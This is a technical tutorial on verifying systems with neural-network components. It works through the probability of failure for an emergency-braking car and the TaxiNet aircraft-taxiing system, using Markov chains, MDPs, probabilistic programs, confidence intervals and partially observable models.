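# Verifying Learned Systems with Probabilistic Programs: Beyond Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes

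## What is being verified, and the terms needed

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets a precisely written requirement. A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its surroundings, and the requirement. Traditionally, it returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a run of the system that breaks the requirement. Chip designers use such tools routinely, and software engineers have found many bugs with them.

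Yes-or-no verification is poorly suited to systems with learned components. A neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images will sometimes miss one, so we cannot prove that the system always meets its requirement, and learning only that it can fail is uninformative. A probability is more useful to an engineer or a regulator, so the task is to bound the probability that the system violates the requirement, given an environment model (the formal description of everything outside the system).

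### A car that brakes for itself

The running example is a car with automatic emergency braking, from Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). A neural network classifies each picture from a forward-facing camera as containing an obstacle or not, and a controller brakes when the car is too close to an obstacle for its speed. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next picture. A system and environment that affect each other over time in this way form a closed loop. The requirement is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead.

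This requirement concerns distances and does not mention the network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends writing requirements this way because correct recognition of a vehicle is hard to define, while a minimum distance is simple to define.

Another reason is that a network's error rate alone does not determine how often the car crashes, as experiments by Dreossi and colleagues illustrate. Their simulated car relied on radar up to 30 metres and on the network only beyond that. Inception-v3, an image classifier, missed a car less than 5 metres ahead, but the error had no effect because the simulated car was using radar at that distance. With AlexNet, an older classifier, only some errors mattered. After a missed detection, the simulated car crashed when it started 45 metres away at 27 mph, but stopped in time when it started from the same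 distance at 25 mph.

### Chains, choices and schedulers

The simplest model that yields a probability is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle in clear weather. The camera takes three pictures before it is too late to brake, and the network recognises the obstacle in each with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier results. (These numbers, and those in the program below, are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) The chain has five states: first picture, second picture, third picture, braking, and too close. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of reaching a state is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that lead there. Only the run with three misses leads to "too close", so the probability of reaching that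 state is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time. In the version used by PRISM, a tool for this kind of calculation, the query for the probability of ever reaching the bad state is `P=? [ F "too_close" ]`, where `F` means "at some point in the run". If a threshold replaces `=?`, as in `P<0.01 [ F "too_close" ]`, the result is true or false.

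Now the driver can approach either slowly, which leaves time for three pictures, or fast, which leaves time for two. Without statistics on how drivers approach, any probability for each speed would be made up. A Markov decision process (MDP) doesn't require one. It is a Markov chain in which some steps are choices made by a controller or an adversary, rather than random draws. A scheduler is the rule that resolves these choices. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a function from the run so far to one of the actions available at that point; if the action depends only on the current state, the scheduler is memoryless.

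Once a scheduler is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The MDP therefore has one failure probability per scheduler: 0.001 for the slow approach and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the fast one. A safety claim has to hold for the largest. In the notation of PRISM's *The P operator*, `Pmax=? [ F "too_close" ]` is the query for the largest probability, and `Pmin=?` replaces `Pmax=?` for the smallest.

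### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is a program that can draw random values, branch and loop on them, and condition on observations, and so defines a probability distribution over its runs. Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming*, describe it as an ordinary program with two additions, random draws and conditioning. Verification needs the unresolved choice of an MDP as well, which Jansen and colleagues include in their language. A program with such choices defines one distribution per scheduler. The braking example, with some weather added, fits into five lines:

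```
1  fog := flip(0.1)
2  observe flip(0.9 if fog else 0.1)
3  frames := choose(2, 3);  seen := false
4  repeat frames times: if flip(0.5 if fog else 0.9) then seen := true
5  return not seen
```

`flip(0.1)` is a random draw that comes out true with probability 0.1, and `choose` is an unresolved choice. Line 1 makes fog present with probability 0.1. Line 2 records that a visibility sensor has raised an alarm, which it does with probability 0.9 in fog and 0.1 in clear air. Line 3 leaves open whether the car arrives fast (two pictures) or slowly (three pictures). Line 4 loops over the pictures and branches on whether the network detects the obstacle, which is much less likely in fog. Line 5 returns true if the network missed the obstacle in every picture, in which case the car gets too close.

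Line 2 is the unfamiliar one. Conditioning means keeping only the runs that meet a stated condition and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. A smaller case in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) has two fair coins and an `observe` statement for at least one head. Three of the four equally likely runs survive, so each goes from 1/4 to 1/3. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) describes conditioning as a procedure: run the program, and if the observed condition fails, throw the run away and start again from the beginning. In general

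P(violation, given the observations) = P(violation, and every observation holds) / P(every observation holds).

In the braking program, fog with an alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and clear air with a false alarm also has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The surviving runs have total probability 0.18, so after rescaling, fog has probability 0.5. The fast approach then fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.13, and the slow one with probability 0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.063. Without line 2, the fast approach would fail with probability 0.034, so the alarm makes its failure almost four times as likely.

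Replacing `choose` with a fair coin would give the average, 0.0965, which is below the true worst case and so is not a valid upper bound. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) give a less artificial example in *noDice*. A vehicle crosses a runway while a plane comes in to land. At each of three steps, the vehicle advances with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and the choice between the two is left unresolved. An imperfect sensor places the vehicle first to the left of the runway, then on it, then to the right. Over all schedulers, the largest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway after those readings is about 3.6%. Replacing the choices with fair coins lowers this to about 2.2%, and Gürtler and Kaminski warn that in other programs the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Trying every scheduler separately would be sound, but a program with *n* flips may need up to 2ⁿ calculations.

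Choices and conditioning also interact, so a verifier cannot find the worst case of each part of the program separately and combine the results. In another example of Gürtler and Kaminski, a fair coin leads either to a branch that returns "true" with probability 0.75 or to an unresolved choice between two further branches. The first of these two returns "true" with probability 0.5, and half its runs pass an observation. The second returns "true" with probability 0.05, and 5% of its runs pass. On its own, the first option gives the higher probability of "true". In the whole program, the second option gives 0.717, against 0.667 for the first, because nearly all its runs fail the observation and are discarded, which leaves more weight on the 0.75 branch. In a program by Jansen and colleagues, a scheduler can resolve the choice so that no run satisfies the observation. The fraction above then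 becomes 0/0, and the conditional probability is undefined.

The five-line program has finitely many runs, and one could write it out by hand as an MDP. The noDice tool does this automatically for loop-free programs that need only finitely many true-or-false variables. If the distance is a real number, or the loop continues until the car has stopped, the program generally has no finite MDP.

### Two descriptions of the same scene

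Line 4 of the program simplifies the real car by replacing its camera and network with a probability. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels in three colours consists of 1.8 million values, each from 0 to 255, so there are 256^(1,800,000) possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. These pictures make up the concrete feature space, the set of raw inputs that the learned component can receive. Almost all of them are coloured noise that no camera on a road will ever record.

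The semantic feature space is the low-dimensional space of meaningful facts about a situation, such as positions, weather and object types. Dreossi and colleagues used one with three dimensions, each scaled from 0 to 1: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. A renderer turns a point in this space into a concrete input. Their renderer turned (0, 0, 0) into a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) into a bright one with the car far off on the right. A renderer can also be a full simulator, a generative model or, if the system under test reads text, a prompt template. Because the space had only three dimensions, Dreossi and colleagues could explore it by sampling 1,000 points and see in which regions each classifier failed.

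In a closed loop with a renderer, the program samples a scene, the renderer turns it into a picture, the network classifies the picture, the controller brakes or does not, and the program computes the next scene from the result. The requirement that the distance stay above 5 metres is defined over the scene, so it does not have to be defined over pixels.

But a bound obtained this way covers only the pictures that the renderer can produce, which here show a single car on one desert highway. A picture taken through a smeared lens does not correspond to any point of the cube, so no analysis of the cube covers it.

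### The request for verified programs

Putting probabilities into the environment model is meant to address a problem with the traditional approach, which allows everything that might happen, plus some things that cannot, and requires the system to cope with all of it. This works for device drivers, but on a road it means that another car may swerve into the lane three metres ahead at any moment. Braking cannot help in that case, so the tool reports a violation. Seshia and colleagues objected in 2017 that such models produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes "useless in practice".

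The three revised their article for *Communications of the ACM* in 2022 and argued more sharply that if the other vehicles may do anything at all, an accident may always be possible. They also argued that learned systems often depend on assumptions about how likely different inputs are, which calls for probabilities, but that the true distributions are hard to establish and treating estimates as exact hides this uncertainty. They recommended using probabilities where somebody can estimate them reliably and unresolved choices elsewhere. MDPs already allow this mixture, but the three thought probabilistic programs would be a more expressive way to write it. They expected people to learn parts of these programs from data, and wanted the uncertainty in the learned numbers to carry through to the result.

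The 2022 article calls, in a single sentence, for extending probabilistic verification beyond Markov chains and MDPs to probabilistic programs over semantic feature spaces. That extension is the subject of the following sections. The 2017 version did not include this request, and the 2022 version gave no method for it, although its authors had already helped build Scenic, a language for writing scenes as probabilistic programs. The 2022 article also states that no general method can exist. Even for fairly simple systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, it is undecidable whether the system can ever reach a given state, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Every practical method therefore makes some compromise, and different methods give different kinds of answers.

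### Four kinds of answer

An exact value is the probability itself. For the five-line program, the largest failure probability over all schedulers is 0.13. This means that in the model, at the worse of the two approach speeds, the car fails in 13% of the runs in which the alarm sounds. All four kinds of answer apply only to the model, and whether the model matches the road is a separate question.

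A guaranteed bound is an upper or lower limit on a probability that is mathematically certain to hold for the model. Suppose a proof shows that the program's failure probability is at most 0.2. If the requirement allows a failure probability of up to 0.25, the proof is enough and the exact value is not needed. If the requirement allows only 0.15, the program does meet it, but the bound is too loose to show this, so the result should be reported as "undecided". An upper bound above the allowed probability is not evidence that the program violates the requirement.

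A statistical bound is calculated from samples and is correct with a stated confidence. If we run the program with the fast approach until 1,000 runs have passed the observation, and 130 of them end in failure, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives an upper limit of about 0.17 at 95% confidence. This means that this way of sampling and calculating yields a correct limit at least 95 times in 100. The limit holds only for the fast approach, because `choose` cannot be sampled until a scheduler is picked, and runs under one scheduler give no guarantee for another.

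A counterexample is a run that violates the requirement, and falsification is the directed search for one. Dreossi and colleagues tested the weaker requirement that the car never collides. They started their simulated car at 25 mph, 40 metres from a stationary car in the middle of a dimly lit road. AlexNet did not recognise the car ahead, and the simulation ended in a collision. One such run refutes the claim that the simulated car never collides, and an engineer can replay it to find the cause. It does not give the probability of a collision, because dim images with a car in mid-road might occur hourly or once in a decade. If the search finds nothing, one may conclude only that this search found no violation within its budget, not that none exists.

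## Modelling a learned system as a Markov chain: an aircraft-taxiing example

The usual way to get a failure probability for a system with a neural network is to turn the network's test results into the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The model is small enough to check partly by hand.

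A camera on the aircraft takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and its angle to that line (the heading error). A controller steers according to the two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels as input. On 11,108 labelled pictures from the industrial partner, its estimates were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average.

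The partner supplied two requirements, both about the aircraft rather than the network. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would take it off the taxiway. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre back.

### From test pictures to transition probabilities

A Markov chain needs a finite set of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 metres and the permitted headings into three classes (left, straight and right) of about 23 degrees each. This gives 15 combinations, plus error states for an aircraft that has broken a requirement. They sorted TaxiNet's numerical outputs into the same bands and classes, which turned the network into a classifier.

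The difficult part to model is the camera. An aircraft in one position can produce countless different pictures, depending on light, weather and dirt on the lens, and nobody has a formula for them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore removed both the camera and the network from the model and put a perception abstraction in their place: a table that gives, for each true state, the probability of each estimate. They filled in the table by running the network on the labelled pictures and counting. Developers already make such counts, known as confusion matrices, when they evaluate a classifier. For heading, the counts and the resulting probabilities are:

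| True heading | Pictures | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Each probability is a count divided by the total of its row, for example 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. In PRISM's modelling language, each row becomes one command that lists the three possible estimates with their probabilities.

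TaxiNet gets the heading class right in 70% of the pictures, but it often classifies a straight aircraft as heading left, and it recognises a right heading only about half the time. A second matrix, with five rows, gives the same information for position, where the network never mistakes one side of the centre line for the other.

The controller and the movement of the aircraft are ordinary rules, and once they are added the chain is complete. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write the general construction as a sum. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

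P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over every estimate y whose control action takes the aircraft from s to s′,

where α(s, y) is the entry of the perception abstraction for true state *s* and estimate *y*. Different estimates can lead to the same action, so a wrong estimate sometimes does no harm.

### Two decisions by hand

The extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), contains the complete PRISM code. In the code, the aircraft starts in the centre band, heading straight. The controller goes straight if the aircraft appears to be centred and straight, or off to one side but already heading back. Otherwise, it turns the aircraft back towards the line.

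From the centre band, the position estimate is "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.010. The chain draws the position and heading estimates independently, so their probabilities multiply:

- Straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614
- Left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121
- Right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

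The correct action here is to go straight, and the controller takes it only about 61% of the time. None of the three actions breaks a requirement yet, because one turn changes the heading by only one class.

Suppose the aircraft has turned right, so it now points right and has drifted one band to the right of the centre line. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The controller makes that turn only if the network reports a left heading, which it does with probability 0.107, and also places the aircraft in the centre band, which it does a little over a third of the time. (If the network reports a left heading but places the aircraft right of the line, the controller goes straight, because an aircraft in that position would already be on its way back.) Both errors occur together with probability of about 0.037, so the chance of two right turns in a row is 0.266 × 0.037 = 0.0098,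 or 0.98%.

Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to the probability of a heading violation, because the network recognises left headings well. If the first decision was to go straight, the heading is unchanged and one turn can't take it past the limit. So the probability of a heading violation by the second decision is about 0.98%, almost all of it from two right turns.

This is far below the network's 30% error rate for heading, since most mistakes lead to a turn that the controller corrects at the next picture. In the dangerous sequence, TaxiNet wrongly reports that the aircraft is heading left, then fails to detect that the resulting correction has turned it right. These two errors are the network's main weaknesses. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave their confusion matrices to the industrial partner, who began retraining the network.

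### What the model checker computes

The number of possible runs multiplies with each decision, so calculating by hand soon becomes impractical. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM automate the calculation, and Storm, a newer one, could also do it. Many runs pass through the same state, so these tools can keep a single probability for each state instead of listing runs. At each step, they update the whole list of probabilities by multiplying it by the table of transition probabilities. Thirty steps take thirty such multiplications, however many runs they cover.

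The query needs a time limit. An error is reachable from every state of this chain, so over an unlimited time the aircraft would fail with probability 1, even with a much better network. Păsăreanu and colleagues limit the number of steps and argue that a short limit is realistic, because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and this system steers only from one waypoint to the next.

With the limit set to 4, which allows three decisions, the published model gives a 1.71% probability of turning too far and a 0.91% probability of leaving the taxiway. With the limit set to 30, these probabilities rise to roughly 25% and 21%. An aircraft that leaves the taxiway in about a fifth of runs is not ready for service, but the system was at an early stage, and the partner was more interested in trends than in the exact values.

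PRISM answered a 30-step query in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The network's size doesn't affect this time, because the chain represents the network only by a table of estimates, whose size depends on the number of classes. The method also needs neither access to the network's internals nor a model of the camera. Given the table, controller and dynamics, the result is exact for the chain, up to numerical rounding.

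### Rejecting doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. They extracted rules from the network, each a set of conditions on the values of particular neurons. If a picture satisfies a rule's conditions, the network's estimate is probably off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The network computes these neuron values anyway, so the check adds little computation. If the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

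Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) pass. On those, the heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. Păsăreanu and colleagues made new confusion matrices from the accepted pictures only and built a second chain from them. Running both published models gives these probabilities:

| Violation | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading beyond 35°, two decisions | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Heading beyond 35°, three decisions | 1.71% | 0.76% |
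| Off the taxiway, three decisions | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading beyond 35°, limit of 30 | about 25% | about 13% |
| Off the taxiway, limit of 30 | about 21% | about 14% |

Raising accuracy by six percentage points more than halves the probability of failure over the first few decisions. A failure takes several mistakes in a row, so reducing the probability of each mistake has a compounding effect.

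Runs in which the system hands over to the pilot do not count as failures, so their probability must also be reported. A picture fails the check with probability 0.179. If the system allows three attempts, all three fail with probability 0.179³, or about 0.6% per decision; with five attempts, the probability is about 0.02%. Both figures depend on repeated pictures being independent. Two pictures taken a moment apart in the same glare would probably fail together, so the true handover rate could be considerably higher.

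### Choosing the controller as well

The guard discards doubtful pictures. A controller can instead receive the result of the check along with the estimate, and behave more cautiously when the check fails. DeepDECS, a method that the TaxiNet study builds on, finds such controllers automatically. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on a simulated mobile robot that travels between waypoints while another moving object may cross its path. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot should wait or go.

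DeepDECS first makes a separate confusion matrix for each result of the check. In the robot example, the check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Of 49,000 test cases, 28,843 pass. When the path is clear, the network classifies it correctly in 95% of the cases that pass and 50% of those that fail. When there is a danger of collision, it is correct in 93% of the cases that pass and 89% of those that fail.

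The method then inserts these error rates into a Markov chain that describes the robot with perfect perception. The controller still needs a probability of waiting for each of the four combinations of prediction and check result. Calinescu and colleagues tried every combination of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers, each with its own Markov chain for PRISM to evaluate. They discarded every controller with less than a 90% chance of a journey without collision. From the rest, they kept those for which no alternative was safer without being slower, or faster without being less safe.

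Adding the confidence check produced better combinations of safety and speed than the network's prediction alone. A second check, which tests whether small changes to the input alter the prediction, improved them further. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. These results hold for error rates measured once, before the robot is deployed. A later paper, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), extends the method by updating the network and then computing a new controller from the new error rates.

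### How sure are the transition probabilities?

PRISM treats 0.107 as the exact probability that the network mistakes a right heading for a left one. The number is an estimate, since the network made this mistake on 211 of 1,972 pictures, and another set of 1,972 would have given a slightly different number. Errors in the estimate carry through the calculation and may grow.

FACT, a tool that Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, introduced for this problem, takes the counts as input in place of the probabilities. Their small example is an online service that succeeded 3,747 times and timed out 125 times. After a timeout, the system tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The tool first leaves the timeout probability *x* unknown and derives a formula for the probability that the request ultimately fails. Here that is 9x / (10 − x). It then computes a confidence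 interval for *x* from the counts, and finally searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula within that interval. The observed timeout rate is 3.2%, which gives a failure probability of 2.9%. A textbook 95% interval for *x* runs from about 2.7% to 3.8%, so the failure probability lies between about 2.4% and 3.4%. (FACT uses a more conservative interval.)

When several rows are unknown, all their intervals must be correct at once, so each interval needs a higher confidence than the final result. The TaxiNet chain has up to eight rows, three for heading and five for position. With eight rows, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.4% for each interval. At that level, the 0.107 could be anywhere from roughly 0.088 to 0.126. If only this number changes, the probability of a heading violation by the second decision ranges from about 0.8% to 1.15%.

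The result is a statistical bound, which takes much more computation than the single value from PRISM. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get beyond a limit of 4 steps (three decisions) in two hours, because each further decision multiplies more unknowns into the formula and the tool must optimise over all of them. The 30-step results therefore have no confidence intervals, although small errors in the table have the most opportunity to accumulate there.

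To compute the intervals for three decisions, Păsăreanu and colleagues ignored every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 pictures with a left heading led to the estimate "right", but at 95% confidence the true probability of that error could still be as high as 0.14%. This hardly matters for the second decision, where it would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the failure probability. But in a system whose requirement allows one failure in a million, an unobserved transition could account for all of the permitted risk.

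### What the result assumes

More pictures would narrow the intervals, but this would not help if the pictures were unlike those the aircraft will encounter. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test pictures for each state are independent samples from the pictures the aircraft will encounter in that state, and that the distribution of those pictures does not change over time. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging and leave it to future work.

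The first assumption requires the mixture of pictures to be realistic only within each row of the table, including the share taken at dusk, in rain or on worn markings. The data contain far more straight headings than right ones, but this does no harm because each row is normalised separately. The row for straight headings also pools pictures from all five position bands, so the mixture of positions within it matters too.

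The third assumption, that position errors and heading errors are independent, is a simplification that keeps the chain small. A single matrix for all 15 combinations of position and heading would avoid this assumption, but it would have 225 entries, compared with 34 in the two separate matrices, and they would have to be estimated from the same 11,108 pictures. There would be few pictures of rare combinations, such as an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, and failures occur from these states.

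The model also simplifies the aircraft's motion by having it jump from band to band, whereas a real aircraft moves continuously. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave continuous motion to future work as well. They describe the whole analysis as average-case, meaning that the probabilities average over all the conditions in the data set. Performance on a particular day can differ greatly from that average. Watson and colleagues measured a heading accuracy for TaxiNet of 91.25% on pictures taken in bright light and 53.87% on dark ones.

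## Where Markov chains and MDPs fall short, and what their extensions recover

### A program is already an MDP

Every probabilistic program already defines an MDP, so moving to programs does not mean giving up the MDP model. In *Bounded Model Checking for Probabilistic Programs* (Jansen, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016), each state of this MDP consists of the part of the program still to run and the current values of the variables. A random draw becomes a probabilistic step, and an unresolved choice becomes a choice for the scheduler. A run that fails an observation moves to a special state for discarded runs.

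One of their examples has a counter *x*, which we can start at 0. On each pass through a loop, a fair coin flip either adds 1 to *x* or ends the loop. Afterwards the program observes that *x* is odd. Although the program is only a few lines long, its MDP has infinitely many states because *x* can grow without limit. Model checkers such as PRISM have efficient methods only for finite models.

Jansen and colleagues therefore execute the program step by step and give the model checker the finite part explored so far. Suppose we want the probability that *x* is 1, given that it is odd. The loop ends at 0 with probability 1/2, at 1 with probability 1/4, at 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. After exploring the runs that end at 0 or 1, we discard those that end at 0, because 0 is even, and get (1/4) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.5. Including the runs that end at 2 raises this to 0.667, and including those that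 end at 4 raises it to 0.727. The results never decrease, and they approach the exact value of 0.75 from below. The third result therefore refutes a requirement that the probability be at most 0.7. This method cannot prove a limit of 0.8, however much of the program is explored, because every result is only a lower bound.

The number of states depends on whether the program's variables are integers or real numbers. *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses integers. It represents a program as a control-flow graph, which has a node for each point in the program and arrows for tests, updates, coin flips and open choices. Combining the nodes with the variables' values gives an MDP whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (Takisaka, Qing and Zhang,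 2026) allows real numbers. Its "program MDP" has finitely many program locations, but a separate state for every combination of a location and real values. Even a braking program whose only variable is the distance has too many states to number in this way.

So the obstacle is the finite model that lists every state, as the taxiing chain does. Such a model can fail for several reasons, and most can be fixed while keeping the model finite.

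### Ten features, ten trillion states

Suppose the environment has ten features, such as the positions and speeds of two other vehicles, the rain and the height of the sun, and we divide each into 20 bins. That makes 20¹⁰ states, or about 10¹³. At 8 bytes per state, the model checker's list of probabilities would take about 80 terabytes. For comparison, Watson and colleagues' model of a small race car has four features (15 sideways positions, 17 forward positions, 8 headings and a 30-step clock), which give 61,200 states.

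The raw count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many combinations may be unreachable and PRISM can store a very regular model compactly by sharing its identical parts. But regularity usually comes from simplifying assumptions. *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani) attributes the scalability of probabilistic model checking to strong assumptions about distributions, including independence. A typical model draws every delay from its own exponential distribution. Rain, light and traffic, however, are not independent of one another, and a network's errors may depend on all three.

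The amount of data becomes a limit even sooner than memory. The perception abstraction needs a row for every combination of values of the features that affect the picture. If only five of the ten features do, there are 3.2 million rows, and 100 labelled pictures per row would require 320 million pictures, compared with the 11,108 in the TaxiNet study.

A program can describe the same environment with ten draws and replace the table with a formula, such as a logistic curve over ten features, which has eleven coefficients to estimate. The formula is an extra assumption that needs testing. The underlying MDP still has 10¹³ states, however short the program is, so the gain comes only with methods that never list them all.

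### A cause that lasts the whole drive

A chain can also be small, be estimated from plenty of data, and still be badly wrong. Suppose that 10% of drives have glare from a low sun, and that the glare lasts the whole drive. The network misreads a frame with probability 0.6 in glare and 0.02 otherwise. Given whether there is glare, errors in different frames are independent. An engineer who pools the frames from all drives will measure a misreading rate of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078.

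If the car crashes after three misreadings in a row, a chain built from the pooled rate puts the probability at 0.078³, or about 0.05%. The true figure is

0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ = 0.0216,

or about 2.2%, which is 45 times as high.

The difference arises because each misreading is evidence of glare. After one misreading, the probability of glare is 77%, so the probability of misreading the next frame is 0.47. After two, the probability of a third is 0.59. The chain uses 0.078 for all three frames because its state doesn't record the light.

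Collecting more pictures does not help. With 10,000 independent pictures, a 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate runs from about 0.073 to 0.083, which puts the chain's answer between 0.04% and 0.06%. A fixed safety margin doesn't work either, because pooling can also overestimate the risk. If the requirement is that the network misread none of the three frames, the chain gives a 22% chance of violation, but the true chance is 15%.

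Watson and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on TaxiNet. For aircraft that start centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, they computed a worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps of 3.0% in constant bright light and 55.1% in constant darkness. A pooled model, which in effect picks the lighting again at random at every step, gave 30.7%. That figure doesn't describe any real taxiing run, and it hides that the system works fairly well by day.

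It may still be roughly right as an average. The network's overall heading accuracy is 70%, so somewhat more than half of the pictures were probably dark. If whole runs were bright or dark in that proportion, the average would be at most about 33%. Pooling is most misleading when the cause of the errors is rare, as glare is, and a failure takes several errors in quick succession.

The classical fix is to add the cause to the state. In the glare example, this means making two copies of the chain, one for each misreading rate, and adding a first step that enters the glare copy with probability 0.1. PRISM would then return the correct 2.2%. Watson and colleagues do the same with separate perception tables for bright and dark conditions, each covering a stretch of 20 steps. They summarise each stretch as a matrix and multiply the matrices to analyse longer journeys. Computing the reusable matrices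 for the taxiing model took a one-time 80 seconds. Without them, PRISM needed 482 seconds for 64 bright stretches in a row.

They also have a rule for when the order of the conditions is unknown. It requires a set of probability distributions over the aircraft's states. Starting from any distribution in the set, a stretch in any of the conditions must fail with probability at most ε, and the distribution after the stretch, given no failure, must also be in the set. The probability of failure over *k* stretches, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 9.6% for ε = 1% and ten stretches. The bound is loose, but it doesn't require predicting the light conditions.

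Each yes-or-no cause added to the state doubles the size of the chain, so ten causes give 1,024 copies of it. TaxiNet's 11,108 pictures would then leave about 11 for each copy, to cover 15 combinations of position and heading. The engineer also has to know the causes and label the pictures with them.

The frequency of each cause is uncertain too, and each drive counts as only one observation of it, however many frames the drive contains. If 10 of 100 recorded drives had glare, a 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 5% to 18%, which puts the crash probability between roughly 1.1% and 3.8%. In a program, glare is a single random draw in the first line, which is much easier to write than a second copy of the chain, but the probability used in that draw must still be estimated from the same 100 drives.

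### Intervals, and what the controller can see

An engineer who does not know how common glare is can use an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. The largest failure probability is then the maximum over all schedulers and all probabilities within the limits. To find it, the model checker picks the worst distribution the limits allow at every step.

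FACT, the tool that computed confidence intervals for the taxiing chain, was slow because it keeps each unknown probability the same throughout a run. An interval MDP lets the probability change from step to step within its limits, which keeps the calculation fast but makes the bounds looser.

For the glare example, let the misreading probability lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.6. Whatever has happened in a drive so far, the probability that the network misreads the next frame is a weighted average of those two numbers, so it stays within the limits. The resulting bound of 0.6³ = 21.6% is therefore valid, but it is ten times the true value because the model now allows glare on every drive. Its validity depends on the limits covering both conditions. A confidence interval around the pooled rate of 0.078 would not, and would again underestimate the risk.

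Convex MDPs replace the separate probability intervals with a single convex set of permitted distributions, such as an ellipsoid around the estimate. This cuts off the extreme corners, because when a state has many possible successors, their probabilities are unlikely to all lie at the ends of their intervals. Model checking remains efficient. But in the usual form, the adversary still chooses a new distribution at every step, so a convex MDP cannot express that glare either lasts the whole drive or never occurs.

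Hidden causes raise a further problem when the model leaves choices open, because an ordinary scheduler can base its choices on the whole state, including glare. A fixed controller avoids this, since glare can be a state variable that no control rule uses. If the scheduler represents a driver who picks the speed, the worst case includes a driver who speeds up exactly when there is glare that affects only the camera, which is pessimistic but safe. If we use the model to design a controller, the model overestimates how safe the system can be, because its best controller brakes early whenever there is glare, which a real controller cannot detect.

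In a partially observable MDP, the scheduler can use only what it has observed. The perception abstraction can serve directly as the model of these observations. At any moment, the scheduler's information amounts to a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. For example, if radar later reveals which frames the camera misread, the believed probability of glare rises from 10% to 77% after one misreading and to 99% after two.

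Beliefs are real-valued, so even a small partially observable MDP generally becomes an MDP with infinitely many belief states. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) brings beliefs into a programming language and defines a program's runs in two ways. In one, a run branches when the program samples a hidden value. In the other, sampling only updates the belief, and the run branches when the program makes an observation. The paper proves that both definitions give the same probability of reaching any belief.

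### Bins that hide the dangerous end

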